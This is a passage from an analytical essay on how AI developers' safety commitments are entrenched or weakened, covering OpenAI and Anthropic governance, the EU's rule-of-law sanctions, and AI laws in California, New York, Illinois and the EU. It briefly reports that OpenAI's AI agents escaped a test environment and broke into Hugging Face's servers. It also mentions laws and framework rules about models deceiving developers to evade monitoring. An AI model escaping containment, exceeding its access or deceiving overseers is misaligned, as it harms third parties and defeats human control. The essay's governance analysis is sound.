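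Until then, he says, the founders and employees together can overrule it. Anthropic created another class of shares for its employees, which lets them vote only on limited matters. Overruling it would not be easy, because Stokel-Walker's report stresses that many parties must agree to change the company's structure. But the employees work for the founders. They may judge independently, and some might resist an attack on the trust more strongly than outside investors would, but their consent is a weaker check than the consent of people the founders don't hire or promote.

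Outsiders have less influence over who becomes a trustee. The founders helped choose the first trustees, and existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating and governance committee. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. An unhappy founder cannot simply dismiss the trustees, but because they choose their own successors, no one outside the group can correct them if they drift from their purpose.

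In October 2026 the four trustees were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat vacant. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body, but not an AI safety body. The trustees can get advice, and since version 3.2 they can order an outside review. But with little expertise of their own, they may struggle to tell whether a revision to a technical threshold is sensible or just convenient.

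The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly requires deferring to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the RSO make that decision, except when the case relies heavily on marginal risk, and they notify the board and the trustees afterwards. To stop a release, the trustees would need the directors to overrule the chief executive, and might have to replace the directors first.

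## OpenAI: changes of board, corporate structure and safety framework

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive directly. It did so in November 2023, but he had his job back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

### A charter under a nonprofit board

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The charter's most demanding promise is that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger for the promise would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The charter has no amendment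 rule, so any protection against changes to it had to come from OpenAI's corporate structure.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary, and that the subsidiary's first duty would be to the charter, even at investors' expense. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting this priority. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

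OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit.

This was much stronger than a safety policy that a company's board can rewrite by ordinary majority. But in the same announcement, OpenAI warned that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

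The nonprofit's directors, not shareholders, elected the board's members by majority vote. Nobody outside the board had much say in its daily work. However, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could intervene if the directors abandoned the nonprofit's charitable purpose. *Non-profit motives*, a press article on the 2023 crisis, therefore slightly overstates the board's independence when it describes the board as "answerable only to itself".

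### November 2023

The board had nine members at the start of 2023, but three left that year and nobody replaced them. The remaining insiders were Sam Altman, the chief executive, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Removing Altman took four votes, so the outside directors needed an insider's vote. Sutskever joined them, and on 17 November they dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with the board, but gave the public no examples.

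Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

By the following Wednesday, Altman was returning as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

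Altman's supporters saw this as the correction of a bad decision. The directors had barely explained themselves, and they came close to destroying the organisation whose mission they were supposed to protect. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The replacement board was not obviously loyal to Altman, since D'Angelo had voted to dismiss him and Altman did not regain his seat until March 2024.

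Toner gave a different account in an interview that May. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had misinformed it about the company's safety processes. She also said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives. In their view, the directors had used their power for its intended purpose and had lost their seats as a result.

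In June 2023, Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important". *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's reply that, as it turned out, the board couldn't.

The two accounts mostly disagree about whether the dismissal was wise, which doesn't settle whether the board was captured. Even a court that rules badly loses its independence if the losing side can have the judges replaced. The episode fits one half of the definition of capture better than the other, because Altman's side did not fill the board with loyalists but did disable it when it tried to check him.

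This did not happen by any of the five routes, because nobody had to use a legal procedure against the directors. The directors had every legal power they needed, but they could not run the company without its staff. The new board could lawfully have dismissed Altman the next day, but its members had just seen that the staff would probably threaten to leave.

In the term-limit cases, organised resistance protected rules better than judges did. Resistance at OpenAI was just as well organised, but it helped the person the board was supposed to check. Chilton and Versteeg's explanation of why some constitutional rights hold also applies here. The employees and Microsoft had money, a direct stake and a way to act together, whereas humanity, to whom the board owed its duty, had no organisation that could apply similar pressure.

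### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work. OpenAI argued that it needed to offer investors conventional terms to raise enough capital, and that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission.

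Former employees, legal scholars and others opposed the plan through a campaign called Not For Private Gain. The campaign's *An Open Letter* argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose was to make sure AGI benefited everyone, and that building AGI was only a means to this. It concluded that the nonprofit would breach its duty to its beneficiaries if it gave up control over how the company built AGI.

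By May 2025, OpenAI was telling California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that the nonprofit would both control the PBC and be a large shareholder in it. On 28 October, after a review lasting more than a year, Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings announced that she did not object to the revised plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Bonta agreed to similar terms.

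The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported several of Delaware's conditions. The nonprofit would appoint and remove the PBC's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee could stop the release of a new product. Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors would have to be people who did not sit on the PBC's board. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors would have to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

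Not For Private Gain later compared the outcome with the old structure and with what OpenAI had planned. The table combines that comparison with OpenAI's own descriptions.

| Protection | Old structure | Earlier plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the company | yes | no | yes, by appointing and removing directors |
| Majority of independent directors | yes | not required | yes |
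| Nonprofit governance of AGI once developed | yes | no | no |
| Promise to stop and assist a rival | yes | no by default | yes, with the rest of the charter |
| Cap on investors' returns | yes | no | no |

The attorneys general saved much of the nonprofit's formal control. They are the clearest example so far of an outside enforcer changing what an AI developer did, because OpenAI could neither appoint nor dismiss them. If the board alone had decided, the first plan might well have gone through.

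But the nonprofit lost its claim to govern AGI, the technology it was set up to steer, and gave up its right to all profits above the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. That may be the better deal if OpenAI is very successful but not enough for investors to have reached their caps. The old arrangement was designed for the case in which AGI produced enough wealth for them to do so, and the nonprofit would probably have received far more then.

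The Inquirer quotes Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board did try to in 2023, but the result does little to weaken his argument.

The more specific problem is that the two boards have almost the same members. OpenAI's page listed 11 foundation directors in November 2026. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. A second director was due to leave the company's board by 28 October 2026. Even after that departure, as many as nine of the 11 could be supervising decisions they had helped make. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". This concern is reasonable, because a fully separate board could be as poorly informed as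 Toner says hers was.

Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee in September 2026, which makes the committee look less like a formality. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Anthropic's trust had no comparable expert on AI risk in October 2026. Still, one member can only persuade the others, and the committee's power to stop a release matters only if a majority would use it against the company's wishes.

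OpenAI also changed its mission statement. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, traced the wording in the nonprofit's yearly tax filings and found that in 2024 OpenAI cut nearly the whole statement, including the reference to safety, and left a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This probably had little legal effect, since the charter still contained its safety promises.

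OpenAI left the promise to stop and assist a rival out of a new set of principles in April 2026, according to a news report republished by Index.vn, but the charter containing the promise was still on its website that August. Without an amendment rule, it is hard to tell whether the new principles replaced the charter or both stand. If OpenAI no longer intends to keep the promise, this is non-application, but nobody will find out unless a rival gets close enough to AGI to trigger it.

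### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, on 18 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. The company called it a "living document" and replaced that version in April 2025.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks tracked | cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
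| Levels | low, medium, high, critical | high, critical |
| Release | only if the risk is medium or lower after safeguards | high-capability models need sufficient safeguards first |
| Further development | only if the risk is high or lower after safeguards | critical-capability models need safeguards during development |
| Rival releases a high-risk system | no provision | OpenAI may adjust its requirements |

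The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards to bring a model's risk rating down to a fixed level. Under the second, OpenAI rates what the model can do and then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, finds the new structure more sensible and welcomes its attention to the risk that a misaligned model causes harm while OpenAI uses it internally. But the commentary also points out that OpenAI generally does not specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". That seems right, because a requirement for "sufficient" safeguards can be strict or lax depending on who applies it.

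The clause about rivals drew the most attention. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI may change its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI's own conditions require it to confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

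These conditions are better than an unannounced retreat, and the clause is more candid than a firm promise that OpenAI would later break under competition. But the last condition is weak because it ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful competitor. If that competitor's system refuses half of all dangerous requests, a system that refuses 60 percent is more protective. Any real limit would have to come from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Anthropic's version 3.0 later made several commitments depend on competitors too.

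OpenAI's management has more control over its framework than Anthropic's management has over its policy, because Anthropic's board must approve any change. When OpenAI announced the 2025 version of its framework, it said that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's remaining risk and makes recommendations, and that OpenAI's leadership decides whether to release the model. Changes to the framework go through the same process. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, which stands unless the board reverses it.

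On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how it complies with new AI laws, in which it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Less than three months later, it announced that it was rewriting the framework.

Two events came in between. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the framework's critical level for cyberattacks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

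Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, and put its largest training run on hold. It also made continuous monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing. Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated it. OpenAI said that its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

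On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The company was still using the April 2025 version of the framework.

This is some of the best evidence that a weakly entrenched framework can affect what a developer does. OpenAI applied an inconvenient label to its own product and slowed down, although embarrassment over Hugging Face surely contributed. But it began to rewrite the rules as soon as a model reached their highest level. That may be reasonable, since nobody in 2023 had experience with such a model. Whether the rewrite weakens the framework will depend on what OpenAI requires of the next critical model.

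The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper is right, the framework stayed in force without the team that specialised in it.

### The compute pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

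Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

If that report is accurate, the pledge is a clear case of non-application. But its wording was so loose that a breach would be hard to prove. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, or 5 percent a year. The words "secured to date" also limited the pledge to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total computing power tripled every year, that fifth would be less than 1 percent of the total after three years (20 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.7). And since the four years had not ended when the team dissolved, OpenAI could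 in theory still have provided the promised computing power.

The pledge had no published accounts, no schedule and no outside auditor. The public learned of the shortfall because insiders spoke to a journalist.

### Three dismissals in 2026

A more recent dispute also centres on insiders. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

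OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI did not make the details public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

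The researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Each case was different:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation while he worked on it.
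- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. The letter maintains that senior leaders knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she reported it within minutes.

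Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research. Many people who handle sensitive material use such messages as a precaution, though they could also suggest that the researchers were hiding something. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

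The public evidence is too thin to establish why OpenAI fired the three employees. A company has to be able to punish real leaks, and OpenAI may have evidence it cannot publish. But the effect on other employees does not depend on OpenAI's motive. If they can't tell what the three did wrong, their safest course is to talk less to outside evaluators and raise fewer objections. An unexplained dismissal can therefore discourage critics, as Poland's "muzzle law" did, even without a written rule.

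The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators and to write down how staff may work with them. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and its critics. They ended by quoting "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a line employees posted in support of Altman during the 2023 crisis, when some 700 of them threatened to leave together.

On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. Their letter cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers wanted answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress cannot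 compel a company to reply.

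## Enforcers from outside: the European Union and AI safety laws

A prosecutor can compel a company to answer questions, but twenty members of Congress cannot do so by writing a letter. On 29 September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena about incidents involving its AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November he sued the company, asking a court to penalise it. He had already acted as an outside enforcer when he reviewed OpenAI's restructuring.

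The European Union was in a similar position with Hungary and Poland while their governments captured their constitutional courts. It tried court orders, fines and withholding money, and it has a much longer enforcement record than any AI law.

### Court orders on judges' retirement

The EU has no general power to review a member state's constitution. Its executive, the European Commission, has to show that the state broke a specific EU rule. When Hungary cut its judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, the Commission relied on a directive against age discrimination at work. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary on 6 November 2012. The court accepted that a country may want a uniform retirement age and a younger judiciary, but held that such an abrupt change was disproportionate to those aims.

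Hungary then passed a law that lowered the retirement age to 65 over ten years and let the dismissed judges choose between returning and taking compensation. Those who had run courts could do so again only if nobody had replaced them, and few judges returned to their old posts. The Commission closed the case in November 2013. The law was a reasonable remedy for age discrimination, but it left the government's new appointees in charge of the courts, which had been critics' main worry.

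The Court of Justice later found a better legal basis. In February 2018, in a case about the pay of Portuguese judges, it read the EU treaty as requiring member states to keep the courts that apply EU law independent. That year a new Polish law cut the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. From July, 27 of the court's 72 judges, including its president, Małgorzata Gersdorf, faced removal unless Poland's president let them stay.

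This time, the Court of Justice acted before its final judgment, ordering Poland on 19 October 2018 to suspend the law. The judges were back at work within days. Parliament had already reversed the change when the final ruling came on 24 June 2019. The early order probably mattered more than that ruling, because Gersdorf's position was still open. She had refused to accept her retirement and kept coming to work.

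The order saved the judges' jobs but did not protect the court for long. Gersdorf's term ended in April 2020, and President Duda replaced her with Małgorzata Manowska, who had joined the Supreme Court as a nominee of the judicial council that PiS had remade.

### A million euros a day

Poland disobeyed another order in 2021. On 14 July, the Court of Justice told it to suspend the Disciplinary Chamber, a new part of the Supreme Court that could punish judges and lift their immunity. The same day, Poland's captured Constitutional Tribunal held that such orders conflicted with the Polish constitution. On 27 October, the Court of Justice fined Poland €1 million a day, which Review of Democracy calls a record.

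The Polish government did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. In July 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another disciplinary body, and in April 2023 the Court of Justice halved the daily fine because Poland had partly complied. The fine ended with the final judgment on 5 June 2023. The total was roughly €550 million, for about 530 days at €1 million and 45 at €500,000.

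The fine was large, but the government tolerated it for more than seven months before changing the law. By then it had a much stronger financial reason to act. On 1 June 2022, the Commission had approved Poland's €35 billion plan for spending EU recovery money, on the condition that Poland abolish the chamber. The plan was worth more than 60 times what the fine eventually cost. Parliament passed the law eight days later, but it was already debating the change, so the timing does not prove that the money caused it.

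### Withheld funds

The EU's most severe sanction is to suspend a country's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty. All the other member states must first agree that the country has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other, so suspension was not a credible threat while both governments were in power.

A regulation that applied from January 2021 avoided this problem. It lets a qualified majority of governments suspend EU funds when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. Hungary and Poland could not stop its adoption, but they threatened to veto the EU's seven-year budget. They dropped the threat in return for a promise that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had reviewed it. The court upheld it in February 2022. The Commission opened its first case, against Hungary, on 27 April,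 just over three weeks after Orbán won another election.

Most of the withheld money came under other rules, which made payments from particular funds conditional on independent courts.

| Pressure | Sum | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Daily fine on Poland, 2021 to 2023 | about €550 million | Poland replaced the Disciplinary Chamber |
| Recovery and regional funds withheld from Poland | up to €137 billion | the Commission cleared the way for payment in February 2024, after a change of government |
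| Funds suspended for Hungary under the 2021 regulation, December 2022 | €6.3 billion | Hungary set up an anti-corruption authority but did too little to end the suspension, and lost about €1 billion for good at the end of 2024 |
| Regional funds withheld from Hungary over its courts | €10.2 billion of a larger total | the Commission released this part in December 2023, after a judicial reform |

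The Hungarian reform, passed in May 2023, strengthened the National Judicial Council, which judges elect, relative to the head of the office that administers the courts. This was a real concession that Hungary probably would not have made without the money at stake. But Orbán's government kept its majority on the Constitutional Court and its power to amend the constitution. PiS also kept control of the Constitutional Tribunal. Both governments gave up specific rules when refusing was expensive enough, but kept the bodies that secured their power.

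The Commission's politics also weakened the pressure. It released Hungary's €10.2 billion on 13 December 2023, the day before EU leaders were to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had threatened to block. He left the room and let the other leaders approve the talks. The Commission maintained that Hungary had met the conditions for the money, but the European Parliament disagreed and sued.

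In Poland, the Commission cleared the way for the €137 billion eleven weeks after Donald Tusk took office. It relied largely on his government's plan to restore the rule of law, although parliament had not yet passed the main reforms. This was defensible because Duda could veto those reforms, and further delay would have punished a government that wanted to comply. But the decision also shows that the change in policy came from the election, after years of withheld payments had failed to bring it about.

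The withheld money may have affected the elections, since Tusk and Péter Magyar both promised voters they would recover it. The size of this effect is unknown because voters had many other reasons to want a new government, including inflation and corruption. If it was large, the EU helped most by punishing the government's conduct with a financial loss that voters could see.

Even an election was not enough to restore Poland's tribunal. Review of Democracy notes that the European Court of Human Rights in 2021 and the Court of Justice in 2025 both held that the tribunal was no longer "established by law". After the confrontation at the tribunal in October 2026, the Commission said that parliament had the right to appoint its judges (Euronews' *EU Commission*, 2026), but neither this statement nor the rulings could make President Nawrocki accept a judge's oath.

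### California: a duty to follow one's own framework

The EU could at least test Hungarian and Polish laws against standards that those governments had not written, whereas California's law on the most advanced AI models mostly holds each developer to standards that the developer writes itself.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased models.

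The law does not specify where any threshold should be or which safeguards a model needs. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer does not have to give notice beforehand, and nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

A developer that is legally required to follow its published policy can still lawfully weaken that policy first. Suppose a framework requires two independent reviews before the release of a model with a certain hacking ability. Releasing the model after one review would break the law, unless the developer had first changed the framework to require only one review and published the new version with its reasons.

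SB 53 has a stricter rule that bars a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A prosecutor could use this rule against a company that kept an old promise on its website during the 30 days while already acting on a weaker one. But the rule only protects the public from deception, so it doesn't stop a company from openly weakening its framework.

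About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave up its unilateral promise to pause. It published the text and its reasons at once, so it did what SB 53 would require for such a change. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

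It may also be unclear which document the law makes binding. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI published a legal compliance document in May 2026. A company could put modest commitments in the legal document and more ambitious ones in a voluntary policy. A prosecutor could answer that the voluntary policy should count too, because SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks.

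The gap is partly deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own practices, since they have most of the expertise, and gives the state evidence to write better laws later. This is a good argument against fixing today's tests in a statute, but a less persuasive one for letting a developer lower its own safeguards without anyone else's consent. The legislature could have required approval for weaker safeguards and let developers make other revisions freely.

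SB 53 does close one route around an entrenched rule. Before 2026, a company could leave a safety commitment on its website and ignore it, and outsiders had little legal recourse. Ignoring the commitment is now a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million depending on severity, though only the attorney general can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest companies it is far less. The attorney general may be able to count several violations, but a company that wants to release a valuable model could easily accept the fine as a business expense.

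SB 53 also protects employees who manage the risk of serious incidents. They may report a grave danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in 2026 seem to be the kind of employees the law was meant to protect. But Tomek Korbak's dispute concerned his communication with the outside evaluator METR, and the law's list of recipients for protected reports does not include evaluators.

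### New York and Illinois

Like California's law, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to comply with a framework they write themselves and applies a 30-day rule to changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must describe their practices "in detail", a phrase missing from the matching sentence in California's law, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

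New York may eventually regulate the content of frameworks more closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the law gives the state's Department of Financial Services, an experienced cybersecurity regulator, broad authority to write rules. The department could use that authority to specify how much detail a framework needs, but setting minimum safeguards under a transparency law would be harder.

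The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger. It would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of the developer's own framework. The final version dropped that prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million.

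California's governor vetoed a stricter bill before signing SB 53, which lawmakers had softened to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED. A company can lobby over which laws an attorney general enforces, even though it cannot abolish the office. Hungary and Poland similarly used the EU's budget to delay the regulation that threatened their funds.

Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside party, under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), audits start in 2028 and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The auditor will check compliance, which should make it harder for a developer to ignore its framework unnoticed. The audit helps less if the developer has already made the framework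 easy to satisfy.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets a standard that does not depend on what developers write themselves. Companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

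These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice, published the month before, that explains one way to meet them. Under the code, a company writes and follows a safety framework. It sends the full text and any update to the Commission's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. The company defines its own risk levels, and may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

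Much of this resembles California's approach, because the company still drafts the framework, but the duty to mitigate comes from the AI Act itself. A company that dropped a necessary safeguard from its framework could therefore be in breach even if it gave reasons. A company that left the code would have to show by other means that it met the same duty.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
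|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its framework? | yes | yes | yes, if it signed the code |
| May it weaken the framework? | yes | yes | only if it still meets the act's duties |
| What must it do when it changes the text? | publish it with a justification within 30 days | publish it with a justification within 30 days | explain the change to the AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

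Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model from the European market, and impose fines. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million. Such a company may worry more about having its model kept off the market, as Poland worried more about withheld funds than about the daily fine.

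The protection the act gives will depend on what the Commission accepts as adequate mitigation, and developers understand their models better than the Commission does. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that existed before August 2025 into compliance. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it is unclear how far it covers a company's internal experiments. The Commission may also wait some time before using even a strong power, since it took more than a year to open its first case under the 2021 funding regulation.

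### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public allegation of a breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

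Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI defended itself by calling the framework's wording ambiguous. The company said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, although the company admitted it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

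The Midas Project replied that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule's wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous.

This looks like reinterpretation, because OpenAI left the framework's words in place and announced a narrower meaning when it had a product to release. OpenAI may always have intended that meaning, but it wrote the rule, and in contract disputes courts often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such principle. Its good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not breaches of the framework, so OpenAI would have to show that its framework never required the safeguards.

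The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty has followed. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

The dispute also exposes a bad incentive. If the law punishes companies for breaking precise promises but not vague ones, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to write vague ones. Regulators can counter this by requiring detail, as New York's law does, or by setting some of the content themselves.

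### California's suit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was far more serious, but SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report it. According to KQED, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The statute also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception during evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it is doubtful that this exclusion applied. But a prosecutor would have to prove both the deception and the increased risk. Any report would have gone confidentially to the state's emergency office.

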